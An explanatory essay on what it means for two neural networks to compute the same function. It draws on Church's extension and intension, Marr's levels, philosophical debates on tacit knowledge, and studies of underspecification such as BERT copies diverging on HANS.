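# When Do Two Neural Networks Compute the Same Thing? Input-Output Function versus Algorithm

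## What does it mean to say that a neural network computes a function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical procedure that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may encode an image, a sentence or a position in a board game, and the output may encode a label, the next word or a move. The network calculates the output through simple arithmetic operations, billions of them in a large model. An automatic process called training sets the coefficients used in these operations. The coefficients stay fixed after training, so a trained network computes a function in the sense that the same input always gives the same output, apart from rounding differences.

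Saying that two neural networks compute the same thing can mean that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, or that they also reach those outputs by the same steps. Even networks with only one or two neurons can produce the same outputs through different steps.

### Neurons, layers and training

Neural networks are built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function of the form σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function, to the result. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 5, weights 3 and −1, and bias 1 computes the sum 6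 − 5 + 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With a bias of −4, the sum would be −3 and the neuron would output 0. A neuron's output on a given input is called its activation.

Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer. In a feedforward network, the simplest common design, each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The network's weights and biases are its parameters. To train the network, engineers collect a sample of input-output pairs, choose an objective function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers that measure. In its plain form, this objective depends only on the network's outputs, so the intermediate steps the trained network uses are a by-product of the search for good outputs.

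A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has more elaborate layers but fits the same description. Software first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network maps the string of tokens to a list that gives, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as the primary training objective of such systems. To produce text, a separate routine picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the string and runs the network again. The same question can therefore get different answers even though the map from token string to probabilities stays fixed.

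Mathematicians who study neural networks find it useful to distinguish a network from the function it computes. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) defines a network as a sequence of weight matrices and bias vectors, a list of parameters arranged by layer. It calls the function the network's "realization" and defines it only relative to an activation function and a set K of inputs. The distinction matters because different arrangements of a network can lead to the same function, as *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, so treating the network and its function as identical would erase the differences between those arrangements. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* still uses "neural network" for both where the context makes the meaning clear. Most people in the field also use the term for both, though the context does not always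 make the meaning clear.

### Functions as sets of pairs and functions as rules

The word "function" is used just as loosely. Students today learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs with exactly one output for each input. *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* traces this definition to Dirichlet in 1829, remarks that until 1870 mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful, and describes its effect as "forgetting the algorithm". In an older and more everyday sense, a function is a recipe for getting from the input to the output.

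In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, the logician Alonzo Church (1941) defines a function as a rule of correspondence that yields a value when applied to an argument. He then describes two ways to decide whether two functions are the same. We can count them as the same if they have the same range of arguments and give the same value for every argument in it, in which case we are treating them as what Church calls functions in extension. We can also count them as different because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always give the same result. Church calls these functions in intension.

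The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Lambda Calculus* compares two rules, one that adds 1 to a number and one that adds 2 and then subtracts 1. Both give the same set of input-output pairs, (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on, but they look like different rules because the second computes an intermediate value, x + 2, that the first doesn't. The entry also warns about Church's vocabulary. Philosophers of language often call two functions intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. Arithmetic is presumably the same in every possible world, so the two rules are intensionally *equivalent* in that sense. "Rule" and "algorithm" are therefore safer words. The extension of a network is the set of input-output pairs it produces, however it produces them. Its algorithm is the series of steps and intermediate quantities by which it gets from input to output.

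Church considered sameness in extension more definite than sameness of rule. Sameness in extension is a single criterion once the range of arguments is settled, though for networks the choice of inputs to compare is important. He called sameness of rule vague. It can be made exact in various ways, relative to some system of notation, but he declined to say which way is the true one, writing that there is "not one notion of function in intension, but many notions". For example, "add 1 to x" and "add x to 1" are different rules under a strict criterion but the same rule under a relaxed one. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how finely to describe the steps.

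### Two networks for the absolute value

Consider two very small networks. Each takes one number x and returns one number.

Network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It has two neurons, with weights 1 and −1, and adds their activations. Network B computes 2ReLU(x) − x. It has one neuron and a direct connection from the input to the output, so it can double the neuron's activation and then subtract the input.

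| Input | A: ReLU(x) | A: ReLU(−x) | A: output | B: ReLU(x) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | 0 − (−3) = 3 |

Both networks return the absolute value |x| for every real number x, not only for these two inputs. If x is zero or positive, A gives x + 0 = x and B gives 2x − x = x. If x is negative, A gives 0 + (−x) = −x and B gives 0 − x = −x.

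*On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* (2019) uses network A's formula as the standard way to write the absolute value with ReLU neurons. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) uses the components of network B. It adds a linear term to a ReLU network to turn a learning problem about ReLU neurons into one about absolute values.

A and B compute the same thing if the standard is extension, as the short proof above shows for every real number. But they do not seem to follow the same steps. Network A sorts the input by sign into two channels, at most one of which is active for any input, and merges them. Network B has one channel, overshoots to 2x when the input is positive, and then corrects by subtraction.

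A and B differ at the level of neurons and connections, which is detailed enough for most purposes here, even though algebra can turn B's formula into A's. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Substituting this for the x that B subtracts turns 2ReLU(x) − x into 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which simplifies to the formula for A. But if every such rearrangement preserves the algorithm, then any two formulas that someone can prove equal describe the same algorithm, and the rule standard becomes the extension standard wherever a proof is available. Anyone who wants "same steps" to mean more than "same outputs" has to forbid some rearrangements, and that brings back Church's question of where to draw the line.

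### Marr's three levels

Work on minds and machines usually draws the distinction in terms from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The hardware level concerns the physical system that runs the procedure.

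Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, neither does paying for them in two piles, and buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall. Marr takes these conditions to define addition. At the algorithmic level, the usual register represents prices in decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9, but other representations and algorithms would also work. Marr observes that general-purpose computers mostly convert decimal numbers to binary, add, and convert back, whereas pocket calculators mostly stay in decimal. At the hardware level, the register may be mechanical or electronic, and a child who adds two numbers from right to left on paper may be following the same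 algorithm as an electronic register.

Writers disagree over whether the computational level includes more than the input-output function. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates the two, while Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that the level also covers why the function is computed. On both views, networks A and B differ at the algorithmic level. Both compute |x|, and either could be run on a graphics chip or with pencil and paper.

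### Different evidence, different predictions

We can prove a claim about the outputs of A and B, but for larger networks, researchers mostly have to run both networks on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Such a claim supports predictions about further outputs. If A and B agree on all numbers, a programmer can replace A with B in a larger program and expect the same results.

We can also make useful predictions about a network's outputs from knowing what it was trained to do, without looking inside it. Ku and colleagues report work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. McCoy and others asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when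 the answer was 29, a number that presumably appears less often in ordinary writing. The result shows that GPT-4's extension is not that of a counting procedure, but it doesn't show which steps led to the wrong answers.

We can use claims about a network's steps to predict what happens when someone interferes with them. Suppose an experimenter forces the neuron ReLU(x) to output zero in both networks. On the input 3, network A now returns 0 and network B returns −3. On the input −3, neither network's output changes. We couldn't predict these results just from knowing that both networks compute |x|, because they depend on how each network's parts fit together.

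Steps can also matter when nobody tampers with them. Suppose a machine cannot hold a number above 100 and cuts anything larger back to 100. On the input 60, network A still gives 60. Network B doubles 60, gets 100 instead of 120, subtracts 60 and gives 40. The two networks no longer have the same extension on this machine, because B's intermediate value exceeds the limit. Exact arithmetic would have hidden this difference in their steps. Marr relied on the same effect in studying vision. Different algorithms, he wrote, "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two successive algorithms for how the brain gets depth from the images in its two eyes, both based on the same theory of what the brain computes. Evidence mainly from psychophysics, the measurement of how people perceive controlled stimuli,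 convinced them that the brain does not use the first algorithm and that the second was roughly right.

So behaviour can be evidence about the steps a system takes, but it is weak evidence if rival algorithms would behave the same way in every case the experimenter can test. Psychologists had taken certain patterns in human behaviour as signs that human thought works by manipulating symbols at the algorithmic level. Modern neural networks now show similar behaviour, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this undermines much of that evidence, because the behaviour no longer distinguishes the symbolic account from its rivals.

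A researcher who has a neural network's parameters can record every multiplication it performs, which isn't possible with a brain. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* why this record is not enough. Without further interpretation, the researcher can describe the network's representations only as lists of activations, and its algorithm only as the complete run of arithmetic from input to output. Every network can be described this way, and the description tells us very little about any of them. Marr said that a cash register carries a digit when a sum exceeds 9. To say the same of a network, someone first has to work out which of its numbers stand for digits.

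## Is Marr's computational level just the input-output function?

Marr put what a device does and why it does it on the same level. If only what it does counts, the computational level is just the input-output function. But two networks with the same input-output function could still differ at the computational level if the why counts too, regardless of the steps they take. Marr's texts are compatible with both views. Shagrir and Bechtel note in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that he never gave a systematic account of the level. He offered theories of particular visual tasks, and philosophers have drawn very different accounts of the level from them.

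### The function alone, or the function in its environment

The philosopher Frances Egan defends the reading of Marr's computational level that is closest to the input-output function. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) describes explanations that identify a mathematical function a system computes, such as addition or vector subtraction. One of her examples is Marr's theory of how we see edges. In this theory, the visual system slightly blurs the array of light intensities that reaches the eye, then takes its second derivative, which passes through zero where the intensity changes most steeply. The formula for this operation has no terms for light, eyes or objects, and it would equally describe a device that filtered something else.

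Egan's function is still a little more than a list of input-output pairs. Theorists usually specify it by a formula or an algorithm, so they can predict outputs for untested inputs. The system need not follow that formula or algorithm, which only specifies the output for each input. Egan also accepts that whether computing this function helps an animal see depends on the environment, and she counts general facts about the environment as part of Marr's top level. This narrows her disagreement with her critics, but she still holds that the mathematical description explains something without those facts.

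Shagrir and Bechtel think the input-output function explains nothing about vision until someone adds facts about the physical world. Their example is matching the images in the two eyes. If each eye sees four dots, there are 16 possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a matching in which each dot in one image matches at most one dot in the other, and the disparity, the difference between an object's positions in the two images, varies smoothly almost everywhere. Such a matching should be the right one because an object is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. The images alone don't supply this explanation. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky surfaces, where a smooth matching might not exist and, if it did, would probably be wrong.

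Bechtel and Shagrir make the same point about a brainstem network that helps control the eyes. It receives signals for the eye's velocity and produces signals for its position, so it computes an integral, a running total of velocity over time. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second has turned 2 degrees. Integration is the right function for this job, and factorisation would be useless, because position is the integral of velocity.

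Suppose an engineer copies this network into the controller of a water tank, where it turns the rate of inflow into the volume of water. The function's extension stays the same, but the explanation of why the function suits its task changes. On Bechtel and Shagrir's reading, the two networks share only half of their computational-level description. Egan (2014) holds that the identity of a computational mechanism does not depend on what its signals represent, so the two networks compute the same thing.

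In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir replies that we may need to know what a system's signals stand for to say which function it computes. His example is a two-input electronic gate whose output is high if at least one input is high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
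| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes OR if high voltage means true, and AND if low voltage means true. Shagrir connects the gate to pressure sensors on a robot arm in two ways, and argues that OR explains the arm's movement in one arrangement and AND in the other. The voltages are the same in both arrangements, so they alone can't determine which function the gate computes.

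A milder version of this problem affects comparisons of neural networks. An image classifier outputs a list of numbers, and a separate table matches each position in the list to a label such as "cat" or "dog". If two classifiers use different orders, their raw outputs differ even when they give every picture the same label. Anyone comparing extensions must first decide how to read the outputs.

### Describing the task

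Many commentators think the computational level only states the task that needs explaining, in terms of what the inputs and outputs represent. Edge detection, for example, goes from light intensities to the boundaries of objects. On this view, which Shagrir and Bechtel call the standard interpretation, the explanation comes at the algorithmic level. Shagrir and Bechtel object that scientists often know the task long before they have a computational theory. Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to lines at particular angles well before Marr. His theory added an exact function and a reason why computing it works.

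The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the name "computational level" is misleading. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* he compares a description at Marr's top level to the statement that the liver filters the blood, since both describe what a system does. In the neural case the description also includes what the inputs and outputs stand for, but Piccinini sees nothing especially computational in that, because the same description would apply even if the system didn't produce its outputs by computing.

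A system can fit an input-output function without computing it. Ignoring air resistance, the time a dropped stone takes to land is proportional to the square root of the height it falls from. We can describe the stone as a map from heights to times, but nobody thinks it calculates square roots. Basileios Kroustallis replied to Piccinini that Marr's level contains more than such a map, since Marr also tries to show that physical constraints, such as the continuity of surfaces, are necessary and sufficient for the process. These constraints make the level richer, but they are facts about the world and also don't show that the system computes.

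Piccinini's objection has less force for artificial neural networks, because they certainly perform arithmetic. It still applies to claims about which algorithm the arithmetic implements. We can know that a network always outputs the sum of two numbers without knowing whether it adds them by carrying digits or looks up the sum in a stored table.

### What a system draws on

Adding and looking up differ partly in what information is stored. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, introduced a level of description for this difference. He called it level 1.5 because it falls between Marr's computational level (level 1) and algorithmic level (level 2). A level 1.5 description states what information a system draws on to produce its outputs, but does not specify the procedure that uses it.

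Suppose three devices each give the distance between any two of ten towns on a straight road. The first stores all 45 distances and looks up the right one. The second stores each town's position along the road and subtracts the smaller position from the larger. The third stores the same positions, subtracts one from the other in the order the user typed the towns, and drops any minus sign. All three have the same extension. The second and third follow slightly different procedures but draw on the same information, so they share a description at level 1.5 that does not fit the first.

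Level 1.5 therefore gives us a standard for calling two networks the same that is stricter than "same outputs" and looser than "same steps". It also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding how finely to describe the steps, because we can ignore the order of the subtraction and still see that the first device is different. But applying it requires knowing what information a system draws on, and it is unclear how anyone could tell that from outside.

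### A language with one hundred sentences

In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans made this difficulty precise with an imagined language. The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

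*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out two theories of what these sentences mean. The first has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example, one axiom is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The second theory has 21 axioms. Ten give what each name refers to, ten give what each predicate is true of, and one is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name refers to. Together with this rule, the axioms that *a* refers to John and that *F* is true of bald things imply that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

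The two theories give the same meaning to each of the 100 sentences, so they describe the same input-output function from sentences to meanings, and we can't tell them apart by asking a speaker what a sentence means. They differ at Peacocke's level, because the first draws on facts about sentences and the second on facts about words. Neither theory fixes a procedure. For example, a speaker who uses the second could work out the meaning of either the name or the predicate first.

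### Quine's doubt and the replies

A decade before Evans asked whether there is any fact about which theory a speaker uses, Quine (1970) raised the same question about grammar in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined that boys at two Danish schools learn English from different grammar books, whose rules allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules *fit* what every boy says, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each set *guides* only half of the boys, since for Quine a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. Both grammars also fit native speakers of English, but don't guide them, because they learned from neither book.

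The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that one of two such grammars can still be the right one for native speakers, because the speakers follow it without being able to state it. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and another divides it into *A* and *BC*. Asking speakers which division is real won't help, because we don't yet understand the question. Saying that any rival grammar would be hopelessly complicated doesn't help either. If that were true, linguists could choose the simplest grammar that allows the right sentences, as they always had, and Chomsky's claim would add nothing.

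Quine allowed that the claim might be meaningful, but he demanded that it make a difference to what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, beyond accepting or rejecting sentences. He suggested, for example, that speakers might be willing to make some transformations of sentences, or some inferences, but not others.

Evans did roughly what Quine asked. He held that a speaker who grasps an axiom has a real internal state that causes her judgements about what sentences mean. He did not call this state a belief, because making those judgements is its only use. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use the belief to protect her family or to harm an enemy, whereas a rat that once got sick from the food simply avoids it. Evans thought that the speaker's state is like the rat's. The 100-axiom theory requires 100 such states. The other theory requires 20, one for each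 word, and every judgement about a sentence involves two of them. Speakers with 100 states should therefore learn and forget differently from speakers with 20.

| | Speaker with 100 sentence states | Speaker with 20 word states |
|---|---|---|
| Learns ten sentences that together contain all 20 words | understands those ten | can go on to understand all 100 |
| Loses one state | loses 1 sentence | loses 10 sentences |
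| Loses the states for *F* and *a*, or for *Fa* alone | loses only *Fa* | loses 19 sentences |

An injury that destroyed ten neighbouring sentence states could look like the loss of one word, so the pattern counts as evidence only if it recurs across many words and many speakers. Evans thought a good enough account of the brain would settle the question outright, whereas Wright argues that we would need the evidence from learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

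Wright also noticed that Evans assigned 20 states to a theory with 21 axioms, leaving out a state for the rule of combination. The philosopher Martin Davies asked whether the missing state could matter. We can build the general rule into the ten predicate axioms. Under the new axiom for *F*, joining *F* to a name gives a sentence that is true if and only if the named thing is bald. The new theory has 20 axioms and again agrees on all 100 sentences. On either theory, a speaker who loses a word loses ten sentences, so Davies turned to how speakers revise what they have learned. Suppose a speaker discovers that she had misunderstood what joining *F* to a name does. She should correct her understanding of all ten predicates if she relies on one general rule, but only of *F* if each predicate has its own rule.

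Davies generalised this into the mirror constraint. Wherever the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker should have a single state that helps cause her understanding of all of them. Wright's main objection is that we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a claim about causes, such as that one brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with *a* in it. The evidence would support this combination equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer a theory with axioms about words. Miller, in *Tacit Knowledge*, replies that Wright's alternative depends on the account Wright rejects.

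This dispute matters little for comparing networks, because Wright accepts that the evidence Evans describes would be highly significant. He disputes only whether a theory of meaning should include what that evidence would show about causes.

Researchers can also run Evans's tests far more easily on a neural network than on a person. They can train a network on ten chosen sentences and test it on the other 90, or switch off one part of it and see which sentences it gets wrong. If the network was trained on all 100 sentences, its success on them doesn't show whether it uses words or whole sentences, so researchers have to rely on the second test.

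### Three functions for one trained network

Marr's cash register adds because its designers built it to add. With a trained network, "the function it computes" can mean the function its designers wanted, the function that would score best on the training objective, or the function its trained weights implement, which is the network's extension.

Suppose that a question appears 100 times in a language model's training text. A one-word right answer follows it 70 times, and a popular wrong answer follows it 30 times. The designers want the model to give the right answer every time. In next-token training, however, the loss on each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives the right answer probability *r* and the wrong one probability *w*, its average loss on the question is

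−0.7 ln *r* − 0.3 ln *w*.

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when *r* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.3. A model that was certain of the right answer would get an infinite loss on the 30 wrong answers. So the loss rewards a model for repeating the mistake as often as people make it. Training rarely reaches the lowest loss exactly. The finished model might have *r* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.2, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other words, for an average loss of about 0.68. The wanted, rewarded and realised functions then all give different outputs for this question.

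People who apply Marr's levels to machine learning do not always say whether they mean the wanted, rewarded or realised function. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend the levels to researchers studying the insides of networks, ask at the computational level both what behaviour is desirable (the wanted function) and what the system is capable of (the realised function). Hamrick and Mohamed, whose work Davies and Khakzar describe, choose the rewarded function. Their example is a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They identify the computational level with the task of choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level with the *learning* algorithm, and Marr's third level with software choices such as the network's architecture. Davies and Khakzar find this useful for thinking about network design, but it does not describe what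 the finished network represents or which steps it follows.

Bechtel and Shagrir make a similar distinction for theories of the mind. They think that Marr wanted to find the function the brain actually computes, even if idealised. Bayesian psychologists, who often cite Marr, describe the function the mind *should* compute given its evidence, and assume that the mind comes close. If we apply this distinction to a trained network, the realised function is the "what", and the rewarded function belongs to the "why" because it helps explain why training produced these outputs and not others. Two networks with the same training data and loss share a rewarded function, but this doesn't show that they have the same extension.

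### What is left without interpretation

Researchers can study the realised function from outside, by running the network, but the algorithmic level is harder to study. He and colleagues illustrate the levels with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. At the computational level, the claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that it first finds the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the matching verb. They put claims about which neurons encode the subject's number on Marr's third level, although an artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic rather than hardware.

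Without interpretation, nobody can make the middle claim, because the only algorithm left to name is the forward pass, the network's complete run of arithmetic. Davies and Khakzar call that a trivial application of Marr's levels. We can use the forward pass to predict what will happen if we change any of the intermediate numbers, but not to decide whether two networks work alike. Two models of different sizes could both find the subject and then choose the verb, but their forward passes would still differ. If the forward pass were the algorithm, almost no two separately trained networks would share an algorithm, however similar their methods.

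Davies and Khakzar divide the missing work into finding out what a network's activations represent and finding out which operations it performs on those representations. A common method for the first is to train a probe, a small additional classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations. They warn that a powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, so its success may reveal more about the probe than about the network. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present, whereas Evans requires a state that *causes* the behaviour. If a model uses a stored record of whether the subject is plural, damaging that record should impair its choice of verb form in all sentences that depend on it and leave the rest of its grammar largely intact.

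## On which inputs do two networks agree?

Networks A and B both return |x|, and a short proof shows this for every real number. Such proofs are rare, and most pairs of networks give the same outputs on some inputs and different outputs on others. The number of inputs on which they agree depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. A claim of agreement is therefore incomplete without the set of inputs it covers and how close the outputs must be.

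### Four standards of agreement

Let *f* and *g* be two networks that take the same kind of input, let D be a set of inputs, and let P be a probability distribution over inputs.

| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement on D | *f*(x) = *g*(x) for every x in D |
| Agreement within a tolerance *t* on D | for every x in D, no number in *f*(x) differs from its counterpart in *g*(x) by more than *t* |
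| Same top answer on D | for every x in D, the same answer gets the highest score from both networks |
| Agreement with probability 1 − *e* under P | a random input from P gets the same output from both networks with probability at least 1 − *e* |

Exact agreement on D implies the other three. It gives agreement within any tolerance, the same top answer (if both networks break ties the same way), and agreement with probability 1 under any distribution that only produces inputs from D.

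Two classifiers can give nearly the same scores but different top answers. If one gives "cat" 0.501 and "dog" 0.499, and the other gives them 0.499 and 0.501, each score differs by only 0.002. Classifiers can also share a top answer when their scores are far apart, as when one gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49 and the other gives them 0.99 and 0.01, a difference of 0.48 in each score. Close scores do guarantee the same top answer when the lead is large enough. If *f*'s top answer leads every rival by more than 2*t*, and each of *g*'s scores is within *t* of *f*'s, then *g* has the same top answer, because the leader loses at most *t* and each rival gains at most *t*.

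Agreement with probability 1 is also slightly weaker than exact agreement. A uniform distribution on an interval gives each point a probability of zero, so two functions that differ at one point still agree with probability 1. ReLU networks can't differ in this way in exact arithmetic. Their outputs change continuously with the input, so two networks that differ at one point inside the interval also differ on a small stretch around it, which has positive probability. Once *e* is above zero, the networks can disagree on some inputs, and the standard doesn't limit by how much.

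Tolerances and probabilities of disagreement also add up over a chain of comparisons. If *f* is within *t* of *g*, and *g* is within *t* of *h*, then *f* and *h* may be 2*t* apart. An engineer who updates a model 100 times, keeping 99% agreement with the previous version each time, could end up with a model that disagrees with the original on every input. Differences don't accumulate this way when each version agrees exactly with the one before, or has the same top answer on all of D.

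### A network that agrees up to 10

Network C adds one neuron to network A and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 5ReLU(x − 10). The extra neuron outputs 0 for every input up to 10, so A and C agree exactly on those inputs.

| x | A | ReLU(x − 10) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | −30 |

How often A and C disagree depends on the input distribution. If inputs are uniform on [−10, 10], they never differ. If inputs are uniform on [−10, 12], they differ on a stretch of length 2 out of 22, or about 9% of the time. On [0, 12], they differ on 2 out of 12, or about 17%. Allowing a tolerance of 1 on [−10, 12] only lowers the rate from about 9% to about 8%, because the gap passes 1 at x = 10.2.

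The 5 in network C is arbitrary. If we replace it with a number *k*, the output at 12 is 12 − 2*k*, which can be any number. So exact agreement with A on every input up to 10 places no constraint on the output at 12, even though there are infinitely many such inputs. With *k* = 500, the network still disagrees with A on only 9% of [−10, 12], but it returns −988 at 12.

We can't say anything about inputs outside D without a further assumption about the networks, such as a limit on how steeply their outputs can change. A's output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and C's by at most 4 above 10. Since A and C agree at 10, their outputs at 12 can differ by at most 2 × (1 + 4) = 10, which is also their actual difference.

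Training only to reduce error on inputs from [−10, 10] wouldn't remove the extra neuron either. Its output is 0 on every training input, so it doesn't affect the error, and the calculated adjustment to its weights is zero. Some training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would slowly reduce the 5.

### From training to deployment

Agreement on the training distribution carries over to deployment only as far as the two distributions overlap. Suppose two networks disagree on 1% of training inputs, and no kind of input is more than 20 times as common in deployment as in training. Then they disagree on at most 20% of deployment inputs. If users send inputs that never occur in training, as with x = 12, no such multiple exists, so this bound doesn't apply.

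McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the effect on 100 networks that were nearly alike after training. They took copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained them further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies started with the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

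On 9,815 MNLI examples kept out of training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Similar scores don't guarantee this much agreement, because two classifiers that are each right 84% of the time could fail on different examples and disagree on 32% of the set.

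McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This works for "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", and every copy got at least 99% of such pairs right. It fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", and the copies' accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

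Because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, these scores determine how often the best and worst copies disagree. The copy that scored 0% answered "entailment" every time, and the copy that scored 66.2% answered "non-entailment" on 66.2% of the sentence pairs, so they disagree on about two-thirds of the swapped sentences. On MNLI, two copies disagree on an average of 6.9% of the examples. The copies were also reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS.

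McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and that each copy reaches one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and others later split the 100 copies by their scores on the difficult HANS sentences, and that this split was essentially the same as one based on which "basin" each copy's weights were in. Basins are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by regions of higher error.

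Networks can have different test scores even when their error rates over the whole distribution are the same. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 further trainings of the smaller version of BERT on MRPC, a task about recognising paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger version of BERT, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 over the distribution, so those runs did differ over the distribution. The choice of test examples has too small an effect to produce a range of 66 points on HANS.

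Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The term applies to both network C and the BERT copies. The training data determine what network C does only on inputs up to 10, and its behavior on other inputs depends on something else, such as the starting weights.

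### What "all inputs" includes

One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to require agreement on all inputs, but "all inputs" can mean at least three things for a neural network.

Mathematicians usually let the inputs be any real numbers, or lists of them. The proof that A and B agree applies to real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has fewer than 4.3 billion values, and the largest is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

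A and B disagree on some of these because B doubles positive inputs, which is also why they differed on the machine with a limit of 100. For an input of 2 × 10³⁸, A returns 2 × 10³⁸ and B returns infinity, which the computer records when a result is too large to store. Two networks can therefore agree on every real number but disagree on some of the numbers a computer can store.

Two networks can also differ as functions of real numbers but agree on every 32-bit input. The 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. A network that returns |x| everywhere except for a narrow spike at 16,777,217 would differ from A only on inputs that the format can't represent.

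For a language model, "all inputs" most naturally means all strings of tokens that fit in its context window. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens, so it can take 50,257¹⁰²⁴ full-length strings, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Shorter strings add only about 0.002%. This set is finite but too large to test two models on every string, so evidence of agreement has to come from samples or proofs.

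Almost all of these strings are gibberish, and many could never come from a text. For example, the software that cuts text into tokens normally turns "the" into a single token, not the separate tokens "t", "h" and "e", although the vocabulary has those too. Two models could therefore agree on everything a person can type and disagree on token strings that only a programmer could enter.

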